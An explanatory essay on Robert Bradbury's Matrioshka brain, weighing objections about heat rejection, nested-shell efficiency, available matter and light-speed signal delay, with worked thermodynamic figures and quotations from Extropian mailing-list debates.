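# Objections to Robert Bradbury's Matrioshka brain: heat, signal delay and unity of mind

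## What did Bradbury propose, and which limits did he concede?

A Matrioshka brain is a hypothetical computer powered by all of a star's light. It consists of several layers of orbiting machines, nested like the Russian dolls it is named after, and each layer runs on the heat given off by the one inside it. The idea grew out of the Dyson sphere, a swarm of orbiting structures. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might use such a swarm to catch all of its star's light.

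Robert Bradbury (1956–2011), who proposed the Matrioshka brain, was an American computer scientist and futurist who also worked on ageing and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. His obituary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) places him among the Extropians, a community of technological optimists. He defended much of the design on their mailing list.

Bradbury set out the design in *Matrioshka Brains*, a paper he wrote between 1997 and 2000 and labelled a work in progress without peer review. When a list member praised it in December 1999, he warned in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (Bradbury, 1999) that it was more a collection of notes than a formal presentation. Some of his views on heat, materials and cooling are therefore easier to find in his posts.

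### The design

Bradbury's paper starts from a star like the Sun, which supplies about 10²⁶ watts, and a solar system with about 10²⁶ kg of matter suitable for building, some 17 times the mass of the Earth. He wanted to use all of that power and matter, which means taking the planets apart.

In a later post, *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (2004) described the ideas behind his proposal. Dyson had pictured a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits. Bradbury complained that some American and Russian scientists had misread this as a solid sphere, and that films and television had repeated the mistake. He combined the swarm with the very small machines that the physicist Richard Feynman and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had imagined. The idea of nesting came from his training in microbiology, where one organism lives off what another produces.

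The basic unit is the node, a single orbiting machine with its own energy collector, computer and radiator. The collector faces the star, while the radiator faces away and sheds heat as infrared light. Nodes at the same distance from the star form a shell, though nothing solid joins them. On Wikipedia's discussion page *Talk:Matrioshka brain*, Bradbury estimated that a full design would have perhaps 5 to 10 shells, from inside Mercury's orbit to beyond Pluto's. He expected the hot inner shells to do most of the computing and the cold outer ones to store most of the information. Radiators and cooling fluid would make up most of the mass, far more than the processors.

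Each shell sits as close to the star as its materials can stand, because shorter distances mean shorter delays between nodes. Titanium carbide, diamond, silicon and superconductors stop working at different temperatures, so a designer can sort the solar system's elements by the heat they tolerate. Iron, for instance, might be used as a liquid coolant in the hottest shells, as an oxide in radiators further out, and perhaps for magnetic storage in the coldest.

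Bradbury also did not want the scheme to wait for exotic physics. In *M-Brain memories*, Bradbury (1999) told Anders Sandberg, who was studying the physics of giant computers at the same time, that he had tried to rely on technologies that people already had or would soon have. Construction could begin with the Pentium chips of the day, and nanocomputers could replace them later.

The nesting can be illustrated with just two shells around the Sun, the inner one at 1,000 K and the outer one at 300 K, roughly room temperature. Sunlight leaves the Sun's surface at about 5,800 K and falls on the inner shell's collectors, which can convert at most about 83 per cent of it into electricity. This limit is the Carnot efficiency, 1 − T(cold)/T(hot). The rest becomes heat at once, and the processors turn all of the electricity into heat as they run. The inner shell's radiators send this heat outward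 as infrared light at 1,000 K. The outer shell collects the infrared, converts at most 70 per cent of it into electricity for computing, and radiates all the energy into space at 300 K.

The same power must cross every shell, because a sphere that stored a star's output would soon hold enough energy to tear itself apart, as the astronomer Wright (2023) points out in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. The temperature falls from each shell to the next one outward, and the outer shell can extract useful work from the inner one's heat only because it is colder.

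On 1 December 1999 the computer engineer Wei Dai objected on the list that the design was highly inefficient, because every computing element would pollute the others with its waste heat. Bradbury (1999), in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, replied the next day that his standard design radiates only away from the star. He said mutual pollution would arise in a cluster of several stars with a brain around each. His answer depends on one-way radiators, because an ordinary warm plate radiates from both faces and would send some of its heat back towards the shell inside.

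### Heat, temperature and distance

Two formulas are enough to test most of the design. The physicist Rolf Landauer published the idea behind the first in 1961. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one. The disorder that the cell loses has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can release is the Landauer limit:

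E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature at which the computer sheds its heat, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A computer at half the temperature can erase twice as many bits with the same energy, which is why cold shells are attractive. Wright adds a small correction. Thermal light carries a third more entropy per joule than heat that flows into a cold bath at the same temperature, so a computer that cools itself by radiation needs only three quarters of kT ln 2 per bit on average, which is still proportional to T.

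The second formula fixes where a shell of a given temperature must sit. A square metre of ideal radiator at temperature T emits σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. A complete shell of radius R has an area of 4πR² and must shed the star's whole luminosity, L:

L = 4πR²σT⁴

For a given star, the shell's radius is proportional to 1/T², so halving the temperature makes the radius four times as large and the area sixteen times as large. For the Sun's output of 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, the formula gives the distances below in astronomical units (1 AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun).

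| Shell temperature | Radius | Where that is | Heat shed per square metre | Landauer limit per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.155 AU | well inside Mercury's orbit | 56,700 W | 9.6 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 300 K | 1.72 AU | a little beyond Mars | 459 W | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 63 K | 39.0 AU | about Pluto's average distance | 0.9 W | 6.0 × 10⁻²² J |

As the temperature drops from the top row to the bottom one, the energy needed to erase a bit falls by a factor of 16, but the radius grows by a factor of about 250 and the radiating area by a factor of more than 60,000.

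In Bradbury's ideal design, the last shell would be colder still, radiating at or somewhat above the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint 2.7 K glow that fills all of space. At 3 K, the formula puts that shell some 17,000 AU out, more than a quarter of a light-year. The true distance would be greater, because the formula leaves out the heat that the shell would absorb from the sky. In his reply to Dai, Bradbury granted that below about 50 to 100 K the radiators become large, and that communication becomes harder as they grow.

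### Why not a Jupiter brain?

Bradbury meant his design to replace the Jupiter brain, a single computer the size of a planet. In *Re: Meme trace*, Sandberg (1999) thought the idea came from the engineer Keith Henson, who had talked of turning Jupiter's mass into hardware to run copies of himself, but Bradbury believed that Perry Metzger, another Extropian, had most probably started it.

On 6 July 1999, in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) introduced the new name to the list and declared the older idea obsolete. He first objected that a Jupiter-sized object cannot use all of a star's power without melting. The radiation law supports this objection, since a body with Jupiter's surface area would have to reach about 18,000 K, three times as hot as the Sun's surface, to shed the Sun's entire output. At 1,000 K, it could shed only about one part in 110,000 of that output.

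A solid planet also has to move its heat to the surface. Heat production grows with volume, which increases faster than surface area, so pumps must push coolant through the interior and use power to overcome friction in the fluid. In December Bradbury wrote that he understood from indirect exchanges with Drexler that even a nanocomputer of one cubic centimetre, running on 100,000 watts, would spend tens of per cent of its power on moving coolant. For a planet-sized computer, he estimated more than 99.999 per cent. He gave no derivation of the second figure, which assumes a machine running at high power. He conceded that a planet-sized computer could work with superfluid helium as its coolant if it drew far less than a star's output.

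The July post also considers a compromise in which many small Jupiter brains are arranged in nested layers. Each brain would warm its neighbours on every side. Packing them closer shortens the delays between them, but past some point the extra shielding and cooling take away more computing than the shorter delays add. According to Bradbury, a Matrioshka brain avoids this problem by sending most of its messages inward, over the shorter paths, and its heat outward.

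In the same post, Bradbury granted that a Jupiter brain may be the fastest machine for a limited set of problems. In December he went further and described a group of cold, superconducting planetoids on a small power supply as a reasonable choice for problems that need much communication and less raw processing. He added that the human brain seems to be built with that priority. His claim for the Matrioshka brain is therefore about total capacity for the largest problems, and someone who cares most about speed of thought can accept all of his physics and still prefer the smaller machine.

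### The limits that Bradbury named

In the paper Bradbury lists five limits on such machines: power, size, material, longevity and thought. His posts help to show what each involves.

- **Power:** one brain can use no more than its star gives out.
- **Size:** a larger brain thinks more slowly as a whole, because signals have further to travel, and Bradbury agreed that growth brings diminishing returns.
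- **Material:** a "young" brain probably lacks the matter to fill its outer shells, so that, as Bradbury (1999), in *Re: seti@home is SORTA WORKING*, estimated, it might run at anything from 50 to 1,000 K.
- **Longevity:** the star burns out in the end, although its owners might slow the fusion by lifting out the heavier elements and putting the hydrogen and helium back, and the nodes would have to hold their orbits all that time.
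- **Thought:** every bit that the machine erases costs heat, and avoiding erasure has a price of its own.

Reversible computing avoids erasing bits, so it can escape most of the energy use that Landauer's principle requires for erasure. Early on 2 December 1999, Bradbury told the list that this energy requirement came from the Bremermann and Bekenstein bounds, but he later corrected himself and credited Landauer. The correction did not change his view of reversible computing, which he summarised as "you pay the price somewhere". A reversible computer needs time to undo its calculations and extra circuits to keep the information that an ordinary chip would discard. Those circuits make the machine bigger, which lengthens its delays.

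Bradbury left other parts of the design open. He thought that the computers in a node would weigh very little compared with the radiators and coolant, and said that somebody still had to work this out in detail. On Wikipedia, he said he had considered the abundances of the elements and the properties of many compounds, but he called the results semi-speculative and asked the editors not to quote them in the article. Bradbury himself therefore raised the objections about delay and scarce matter, and his critics have mostly disagreed with him about how much these problems would limit the design.

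On 17 May 2009, answering a request for references on the same Wikipedia page, Bradbury wrote that in about a decade of promoting the idea he had never heard anyone call it impossible. He said the worst criticism came from prominent astrophysicists who study gravitational microlensing, the brief brightening of a distant star when the gravity of an unseen object in front of it bends its light. Bradbury thought Matrioshka brains might explain some of these events, but the astrophysicists refused to consider it.

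However, a design can be possible and still not be worth building. Dai had told Bradbury ten years earlier that the design wasted energy. That objection is more serious than a refusal to look, because it would count against building a Matrioshka brain even if every part worked. Wright has since reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, finding little or no advantage in nesting shells for computation.

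## Does nesting shells make good use of heat and matter?

Bradbury argued for several shells mainly because one shell would waste most of the starlight. In July 1999 he estimated that a single shell of computers would use about 30 per cent of the star's power, while nested shells might use 80 to 90 per cent. Some critics think the inner shells would overheat. Wright accepts that they could stay cool enough, but calculates that they add no computation. Others object that the cold outer shells would take most of the solar system's building material and provide little benefit.

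### Could the inner shells cool?

After several years of thinking about the design, Spike Jones (2012) concluded in *MBrain heat rejection* that a Matrioshka brain could not collect a large part of a star's energy, because its inner nodes would become too hot for "electronic devices we know today" to last. Jones, who was surprised by this result, gave no figures. Another list member, Rafal Smigrodzki, suggested putting the nodes on elliptical orbits, so that each would compute fast in full sunlight and then cool in the shade of others further out. Jones liked the idea but did not want the nodes' paths to cross.

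In February 2024, a commenter on Wikipedia's discussion page raised a broader objection to nesting shells. A single shell has a star on one side and cold space on the other. The commenter argued that a second shell would cut the first one off from the cold, and that the gap between them would slowly warm until the inner shell could no longer extract useful energy.

The gap does warm, but very little if the two temperatures are far apart. Suppose the outer shell radiates equally from both faces, without the one-way radiators that Bradbury relied on. Each square metre of the inner shell, at temperature T₁, must shed σT₁⁴ watts of the star's power. The outer shell, at T₂, sends σT₂⁴ watts back to it. The back-heating therefore increases the inner shell's load by this fraction:

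(T₂/T₁)⁴

For shells at 1,000 K and 300 K, radiation from the outer shell adds 0.8 per cent to the heat the inner shell must radiate, which warms the inner shell by about 2 K. The effect is small because the outer shell is eleven times as wide, so almost all the radiation it emits inward misses the inner shell and reaches the outer shell's far side. Wright finds the same fourth-power dependence on temperature for the light that a shell returns to its star. He adds that optical circulators, which send light along different paths depending on its direction, could in principle prevent this return entirely.

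In crowded shells, however, a neighbour at 900 K would add 66 per cent to the load of a shell meant to run at 1,000 K and would heat it to about 1,130 K. Among nodes that all have nearly the same temperature, this added fraction approaches 1. Jones pictured nodes about a metre apart, so crowding may explain part of his result.

Jones's choice of electronics probably explains much of the rest. If chips have to stay below about 400 K, the radiation law means that a complete shell of them must be at roughly the Earth's distance from the Sun or farther. That rules out Bradbury's suggestion of starting with Pentium chips, at least for the hot shells. For those, he had in mind computers made of diamond, aluminium oxide or titanium carbide. Aluminium oxide and titanium carbide stay solid above 2,000 K, but that doesn't show that computers made of them would work at such temperatures, and the diamond-like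 computers were only proposals. Jones's objection therefore applies to a brain made of ordinary chips, but whether it applies to Bradbury's depends on whether his heat-resistant computers could be built and would work.

### Does a second shell add any computation?

An exchange on the Extropians list in December 1997 anticipated the reasoning behind Wright's result. Wei Dai had looked for ways to cool computers to near absolute zero, so that erasing bits would take less energy. The economist Robin Hanson replied that erasing a bit costs one bit of entropy at any temperature. Hanson (1997) wrote in *the ultimate refrigerator* that the real resource is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. If erasing bits in the cold really saved anything, one could erase them there, reverse the process in the heat and have a perpetual motion machine.

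Wright does this kind of accounting for a star and its shells. Take one shell at temperature T around a star whose surface is at T\*. Ideal engines turn a share 1 − T/T\* of the light into work, and each erased bit takes ¾kT ln 2 of that work. Dividing the work by the cost gives the number of bits that the shell can erase each second:

r = C × (1/T − 1/T\*)

Here C stands for 4L/(3k ln 2), which is the same for every shell around a given star. Now put a shell at T₁ inside a shell at T₂. The inner shell runs on starlight:

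r₁ = C × (1/T₁ − 1/T\*)

The outer shell receives the same power, but as infrared light at T₁:

r₂ = C × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

When the two rates are added, 1/T₁ cancels:

r₁ + r₂ = C × (1/T₂ − 1/T\*)

At the Landauer limit, the two nested shells together perform exactly as many erasures as the outer shell would alone. For the Sun's output, a solar surface at 6,000 K and shells at 1,000 K and 300 K, the total is about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. The inner shell does 26 per cent of them, although Bradbury had expected the hot inner shells to do most of the computing. Without the inner shell, the outer shell would receive sunlight instead of infrared and could do them all.

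An engine reaches the Carnot limit only by running infinitely slowly. Wright therefore repeats the calculation with the endoreversible limit for a heat engine running at maximum power, 1 − √(T(cold)/T(hot)). With these engines, the two shells together do 19 per cent less computation than the 300 K shell alone. The inner shell adds some computation, but the outer one loses more, because adding the inner shell cuts the share of incoming power that the outer shell's engines turn into work from 78 per cent to 45 per cent.

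Wright generalises this by writing the efficiency as 1 − (T(cold)/T(hot))ᵐ, where m is 1 for ideal engines and ½ for endoreversible ones. The change in computation from adding the inner shell is then proportional to

[(T₂/T₁)ᵐ − (T₂/T\*)ᵐ] × [(T₂/T₁)¹⁻ᵐ − 1]

The first bracket is positive because the inner shell is cooler than the star. The second is negative when m is less than 1 because the outer shell is cooler than the inner one. The inner shell therefore does harm for any m between 0 and 1.

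Wright says this holds for any efficiency model, but the proof covers only engines that obey his formula. If every collector instead turned 30 per cent of its incoming light into electricity, whether that light came from the star or from another shell, the outer shell would lose nothing by receiving infrared, and all of the inner shell's work would add to the total. The table compares the three cases, with the 300 K shell alone set at 100 in each row.

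| Engines | 1,000 K shell | 300 K shell outside it | Both together | 300 K shell alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 26 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| Endoreversible | 23 | 58 | 81 | 100 |
| Fixed 30 per cent | 30 | 100 | 130 | 100 |

The last row uses Bradbury's own figure for a single shell. Nesting can therefore make up for poor collectors if the infrared collectors are as good as those for sunlight. The advantage disappears as collectors approach the ideal, and Bradbury was designing for a civilisation with very advanced technology.

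### Which computers gain from reused heat?

Wright's result also depends on cold computers needing less energy per operation. If each operation instead uses a fixed amount of energy, well above the Landauer limit, the number of operations depends only on the total work, and the same energy can do work in each shell on its way out. A single 300 K shell can extract work equal to 0.95 times the star's output, and adding the 1,000 K shell raises this to 1.53 times. Wright calculates that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K would yield 3.56 times the output, and infinitely many shells between 1,000 and 10 K about 5.4 times. With endoreversible engines, the five shells would yield about 2.3 times.

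These totals break no law of physics, because they count the same energy again in each shell that reuses it. Wright accepts that computers of this kind might justify a Matrioshka brain. Ordinary chips are of this kind, so the electronics that would gain most from nesting are also the kind that Jones found would overheat.

Bradbury was counting on Drexler's rod logic, a mechanical computer built from rods about a nanometre wide. A knob on one rod blocks or frees another, and combinations of these moves carry out logical operations. In December 1999 Bradbury described such computers as reversible, with very little energy lost to friction. That is true of the logic gates, each of which loses about 0.013 zeptojoules per cycle (a zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joules), according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999). This is less than a two-hundredth of the Landauer limit at room temperature.

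Resetting one of the registers, which store the bits, dissipates about kT ln 2, or 2.9 zeptojoules at 300 K. Freitas describes a processor with a million gates and ten thousand registers that runs at about a billion cycles per second on 60 nanowatts. Friction in the gates accounts for 13 nanowatts. If every register resets once per cycle, erasure accounts for at least 29 nanowatts. On these figures, rod logic uses more than twice as much energy for erasure as for its gates, and the energy needed for erasure falls as the temperature falls. Wright's main result therefore applies to most of the energy it uses, and nesting gains little.

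A more fully reversible machine could avoid most of these resets. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* explains one method, the retractile cascade. The computer keeps its inputs and every intermediate state until it reaches an answer, copies the answer to an output register, and then runs the calculation backwards. Only the output register needs erasing, and the slower the other steps run, the less energy they lose. In *Singularity heat waste*, Bradbury (2006) said such a computer could run on almost no energy, but he expected chip makers to try everything else first.

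Later designs show how large the saving might be. *Back to the Future* (2018) describes a mechanical scheme by Ralph Merkle and colleagues that replaces sliding rods with rotary joints. Merkle's team calculates that one reversible gate would lose 3.9 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per operation, about 74,000 times less than the minimum for an irreversible computer. Nobody can yet manufacture such a device. In *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, Frank and Shukla (2021) argue from quantum thermodynamics that reversible machines can in principle get around the Landauer limit, but they leave open how small the loss can be at a given speed.

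If friction dissipates the same energy at every temperature, a reversible computer falls under Wright's exception, and reusing heat in nested shells is worthwhile. If friction falls in proportion to temperature, the gain disappears. Wright also notes that a reversible computer still has to correct its errors, which creates entropy it must get rid of. A machine that uses 1/74,000 as much energy per operation needs 74,000 times as many gates, running at the same speed, to use a star's full output, so its builder might run out of matter long before running out of power.

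Dai thought reversible computing called for a different design. His computing core would never erase anything, but would send unwanted bits to erasure sites at the edge of the civilisation or around black holes. The core could be a single supercooled sphere. Bradbury found the black holes very interesting but suspected that they would be hard to use. He rejected the sphere because cooling it below the 2.7 K of the sky would take a great deal of energy and, like a Jupiter brain, it would use its power to pump coolant.

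### Would superconductors help?

Dai was responding to *Matrioshka Brain detail*, an earlier message to the list in which Davis (1999) asked whether superconducting computers, which have no electrical resistance, might run almost without waste heat. Davis imagined a planet-like mass of them soaked in a coolant of liquid hydrogen or helium that flowed through without friction.

Bradbury replied that the heat comes much more from erasing bits than from resistance. He also said that only helium, of Davis's two liquids, becomes a superfluid. His own design already had superconducting shells, but they were among the outermost and colder than liquid nitrogen. Liquid nitrogen boils at 77 K, and at the Sun's full output a shell at that temperature would lie about 26 AU out, between Uranus and Neptune. Bradbury concluded that superconducting supercomputers "don't buy you very much", because a designer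 still has to choose between erasing bits and taking time to reverse calculations.

A computer divided into orbiting nodes still needs coolant. Bradbury quoted Drexler's *Nanosystems* for the figure that mechanical logic running at a billion cycles per second would release about 10¹² watts per cubic metre, more than any known method could remove from a solid block. In a computer of one cubic centimetre, the coolant already moves at close to the speed of sound. Pumping it harder makes the flow turbulent and takes more power. Thicker channel walls can withstand more pressure, but they conduct heat more slowly and push the processors further apart.

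In February 2000, Bradbury conceded that even small orbiting nodes would use a sizeable share of their power to move coolant against friction in the fine channels. Superfluid helium was the only solution he had thought of. The following year, he hoped that carbon nanotubes might carry heat away without any fluid, although the distances involved were still at most about a thousandth of a millimetre.

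Pumping by itself does not favour one shell over several. If it takes the same share of the work in every shell, it reduces the totals for both designs by the same proportion. But coolant is heavy, and the nested design already needs a great deal of matter.

### Is there enough matter?

At the Landauer limit, the computation of a large shell is roughly proportional to 1/T. Its radius is proportional to 1/T², so computation grows as the square root of the radius. Mass presumably grows with the shell's area, and therefore with the square of the radius. Wright combines these into one rule:

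computation ∝ mass^(1/4)

Doubling the mass increases the computation by about 20 per cent, so it takes sixteen times the mass to double the output. For tasks that use a fixed amount of energy, a single shell has even less room to improve, because at 300 K it can already turn 95 per cent of the starlight into work. (Wright prints this as 1 − √(300/6000), but the square root is an error and would give 78 per cent.) Wright concludes that the best use of matter is generally a small, hot sphere.

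The next table applies the rule to Wright's five temperatures around the Sun. The last column shows the mass per square metre if one shell used all of Bradbury's 10²⁶ kg.

| Single shell | Radius | Computation at the Landauer limit (300 K = 1) | Matter per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.155 AU | 0.26 | 14,800 kg |
| 300 K | 1.72 AU | 1 | 120 kg |
| 100 K | 15.5 AU | 3.1 | 1.5 kg |
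| 30 K | 172 AU | 10 | 12 g |
| 10 K | 1,550 AU | 32 | 0.15 g |

Office paper weighs about 80 grams per square metre, so the two coldest shells, including their collectors, computers and radiators, would have to be far thinner than paper. This also limits Wright's exception, because the three warmest shells provide 2.2 of his 3.56 units of work, and the other 1.36 depend on structures that could hardly be built from Bradbury's supply of matter.

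Bradbury doubted in his paper that the planets could supply enough material for a full layer at superconductor temperatures, and he remarked that small, hot brains might be better. At 77 K, his entire supply of material would come to about half a kilogram per square metre of the layer, including radiators and coolant.

Some elements would run short before others. Bradbury suspected that the supply of gallium arsenide, a semiconductor, would limit some shells, and he noted on Wikipedia that tungsten withstands great heat but is not very abundant. In another post from February 2000, he worried about having enough copper and niobium for the superconducting coils of the electromagnetic launchers that would throw pieces of Mercury into space. He thought that if those shortages could be avoided, Mercury alone would supply a first version within weeks. Carbides, nitrides and oxides of common elements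 could replace some of the rarer materials.

A short student paper from the University of Leicester, *Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017), gives a much larger estimate of the mass. It calculates that eleven shells would need 1.2 × 10²⁸ kg of iron, more than the solar system holds outside the Sun. The calculation assumes that the shells are solid iron a metre thick and that all eleven have the same radius. A swarm of nodes would need far less than a metre of iron, so the estimate barely applies to Bradbury's design.

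A Wikipedia commenter who signed as Chris made the stronger case. He granted that nesting is the most energy-efficient arrangement but called it close to the worst use of mass, because the outer shells hold most of the matter and do very little computing. He preferred one small shell, somewhere between the orbits of Mercury and Venus. Bradbury answered that most of the mass is in radiators and coolant, and that his design already accounted for these factors by giving each layer materials and tasks suited to its temperature.

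The first part of this answer supports Chris's objection, because the radiator area needed grows rapidly as the temperature falls. Chris was wrong to say that the outer shells must compute little, but right that they do less computing for their mass. In the two-shell example, the inner shell has less than 1 per cent of the outer shell's area but does 26 per cent of the computing, about 44 times as much per square metre as the outer shell. Bradbury's better point is that some materials cannot withstand the heat of a hot shell, and that a cold shell can be worth having to store information even if it computes little.

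The objections about heat and mass therefore support opposite changes to the design. At the Landauer limit, a builder with plenty of matter should drop the inner shell, while one short of matter should drop the outer shell.

Bradbury's paper also describes a late stage in which the brain has a radius of 5 AU and a temperature below 30 K. With the Sun at full strength, however, a complete shell at 5 AU would settle at about 176 K. Cooling it to 30 K would require dimming the Sun more than a thousandfold. Bradbury did imagine removing material from the Sun to make it smaller and cooler, so his figures are consistent if he meant the late stage to have such a star. Each joule could then erase about six times as many bits as at 176 K, but the brain as a whole would erase bits about 200 times more slowly.

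## Can a computer the size of a solar system be one mind?

The nodes of a Matrioshka brain have to stay far apart to keep cool, so messages between them take a long time. Light takes about 2.6 minutes to cross the 1,000 K shell, 29 minutes for the 300 K shell and 11 hours for the 63 K shell. A table in Bradbury's paper lists communication times from milliseconds in a human brain to hours or days in a Matrioshka brain with many layers.

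Better wiring cannot remove this delay. In July 1999 Bradbury cited the computer scientist Paul Vitányi's result that even links through extra dimensions would not help if nothing travels faster than light. The star also blocks the shortest routes. In *Fermi Paradox and Transcension*, Sandberg (2012) considered relaying messages around a shell in short hops. For two nodes 57 degrees apart, his formulas imply that ten hops lengthen the path by only 4 per cent and cut the transmitting power to about a ninth. For nodes on opposite sides of the shell, the route around it is 57 per cent longer than the line through the star.

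The effect of a signal delay depends on how fast the parts work. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015), Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system, L, with the time its parts take to complete one processing step, t. Signals in a human brain take from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so L/t is between about 0.1 and 10. A microprocessor takes about a nanosecond per step and a signal crosses the chip in about a third of that, so its ratio is also not far from 1.

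Sandberg then works out how large a system can be if its signals move at the speed of light and L must not exceed t. A signal has to cross the whole diameter, 2R, within one step:

R < tc/2

A synchronised computer with nanosecond steps can have a radius of at most 15 cm, or half that if a reply must also arrive within the step. A planet-sized one with a radius of 6,000 km could take 25 steps a second, and one filling the 1,000 K shell could take one step every 2.6 minutes. If a second of human thought takes 100 steps, the same thought would take more than four hours on the 1,000 K shell, two days on the 300 K shell and 45 days on the 63 K shell.

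### Would fast minds live close together?

Keith Henson, whom Sandberg credited with the idea of the Jupiter brain, came to think that such delays ruled out very large minds. His article *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (2012) is about uploads, human minds copied into computers. Henson estimates from human reaction times that the brain runs at the equivalent of about 200 cycles a second. Hardware running at 200 million cycles a second, which is slow for a modern chip, could therefore run an upload a million times faster than a brain. He expects uploads to compete to think faster until they reach the physical limit.

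The outside world would seem almost frozen to a mind running a million times faster than a human's. Henson assumes that people will tolerate a two-second pause in conversation. At that speed, the pause lasts two microseconds of real time, in which light can travel 300 metres and back. He therefore pictures communities on spheres 300 metres across, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling, each with up to 28 million minds and a power supply of 540 gigawatts. Each further tenfold increase in speed would cut the population a hundredfold. Henson concludes that surrounding a star with computers is no longer practical.

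He greatly overstates one of the delays. He says an upload would wait 2,169 subjective years for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit, but light makes that round trip in about 33 minutes, and a million times 33 minutes is about 63 years. His waits for the far side of the Earth and for the Moon are also about twice too long. The table gives the corresponding delays for the three shells.

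| Shell | Light crosses in | Message and reply | Subjective wait at a millionfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 2.6 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 10 years |
| 300 K | 29 minutes | 57 minutes | 109 years |
| 63 K | 11 hours | 22 hours | 2,500 years |

The correction does not affect the 300-metre limit, which follows from the two-second pause. It does make the signal delay across the inner shell seem shorter, closer to the wait between letters in a slow correspondence than to a historical age.

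Tim Freeman, commenting on the article, agreed that organised communities of fast uploads might be small, but denied that they would leave the rest of space alone. If each community founds more than one new community, and those do the same, they will eventually fill the universe with computers, though as "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms". Henson's argument is therefore much stronger against one big mind than against a swarm.

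Communities in orbit would also need to be less crowded than his. A disc 300 metres wide on the 1,000 K shell receives about 4 gigawatts of sunlight, enough for roughly 200,000 of his fast minds. The same disc on the 300 K shell would support about 1,600. Mirrors could bring in more light, but the extra heat would require larger radiators.

Others doubt that everyone would choose the highest speed. The essay *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* makes a case much like Henson's, and several commenters replied that a fast mind could wait, or run more slowly when it had reason to. Henson later considered, in September 2024, whether data centres up to 400 times the area of the Earth might explain the strange dimming of Tabby's Star, which most astronomers attribute to dust. The builders of such a data centre would have to tolerate delays of about 1.5 seconds, and he granted that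 he would then be "wrong about a million-to-one speedup", at least for them. Zaiboc (2024), in *ETs/Aliens*, pointed out that such a data centre could contain many smaller clusters.

Sandberg replies to this kind of argument that a large system can be a hierarchy, in which small groups of processors stay synchronised internally and exchange messages with other groups on a slower timescale. To a civilisation built this way, the universe could seem to move at a convenient speed, even though it seems frozen to each individual member.

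Slower clocks would allow larger synchronised groups but, on Sandberg's figures, would not unite the whole machine. Running a reversible computer at 3 per cent of its speed cuts its heat a thousandfold and allows each group to be about 32 times as wide. If the computer cools only through its surface, however, the reduced heat allows the whole machine to be 1,000 times as wide. At that size, it would contain about 32,000 times as many groups.

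Spike Jones (2023), in *mbrains and latency*, answered Henson along similar lines. He compared a node to a person because it does a great deal of work before sending a complex message, whereas a neuron sends a simple pulse. People can develop ideas together despite delays between them, and Jones suggested calling the whole machine an "MSociety". On his account, the machine could still work despite the delays, but it would not be one brain, at least in the ordinary sense.

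"One mind" can mean several things, and signal delay affects each differently. A Matrioshka brain might be a single problem-solver, whose parts all contribute to the same answer. It might be a single agent, whose parts pursue the same aims. Or it might be a single conscious subject, whose experiences all belong to one point of view.

### One problem-solver

In his paper, Bradbury conceded that a larger brain is slower only at integrated thoughts, which draw on the whole machine. Separate parts can each pursue independent thoughts at full speed, so the best size depends on the problem.

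A simple model makes this more exact. Suppose a problem needs W operations and n rounds of messages across the whole machine, and the machine can do C operations a second. If it has to wait for each round before continuing, it finishes in roughly

W/C + n × 2R/c

A single shell at 1,000 K does only 26 per cent as much computing as one at 300 K if both work at the Landauer limit, but messages cross it eleven times faster. The larger 300 K shell finishes a problem first only if it has more than about nine minutes of work to do between rounds of messages. That would be true of a search through a huge number of separate possibilities, but not of a calculation in which each step needs the last result from the other side of the shell. A million such steps would take the 300 K shell 54 years.

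Designers can avoid some of the waiting. List member Alan Eliasen asked why anyone would scatter such fast nodes instead of building one compact machine. In his reply, *sjbrain calcs*, Leitl (2003) thought that cooling would limit a solid block of computing to about a cubic metre, but that nodes which often needed to communicate would cluster together. Robbie Lindauer suggested that nodes could also work through the likely scenarios in advance and keep the right one when the message arrived. Sandberg replied in August 2003 that this was essentially an ordinary computer cluster on a larger scale, with long delays.

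This works well only if there are few likely messages. The amount of communication also depends on the design. Sandberg noted that a passive archive needs almost none, while in a solid machine where every node communicates with every other, it grows as the sixth power of the radius, because the number of nodes grows as the cube of the radius and the number of pairs grows as the square of the number of nodes.

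Weird Things' *dissecting the one supercomputer to rule them all* (2018) objects that a machine that must route and divide its tasks like this would resemble the internet, so its builders might as well decentralise it. Bradbury's swarm already consists of separate nodes. If they can combine their results, they are one problem-solver in the sense that matters here, and signal delay only makes them slow on some problems.

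### One agent

In a 1997 exchange on the Extropians list, Paul Hughes argued that signal delays would make the parts of a mind spread over a large volume diverge. While a signal travels between two centres of thought, both keep changing. If the delay is long enough, their wills and outlooks may become too different for them to count as the same intelligence. Hughes thought a single identity would therefore be very complicated to achieve across a planet and very unlikely across a solar system.

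Dan Clemmensen replied that a nerve pulse takes about as long to cross a human brain as light takes to cross a star. This is wrong for the Sun, because light takes 4.6 seconds to cross it, at least 40 times as long as a nerve pulse takes to cross a brain. A Matrioshka brain is also far larger than its star. Clemmensen's better argument was that if a human mind is a society of interacting parts, as the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed, then having many centres does not by itself prevent something from being a single mind.

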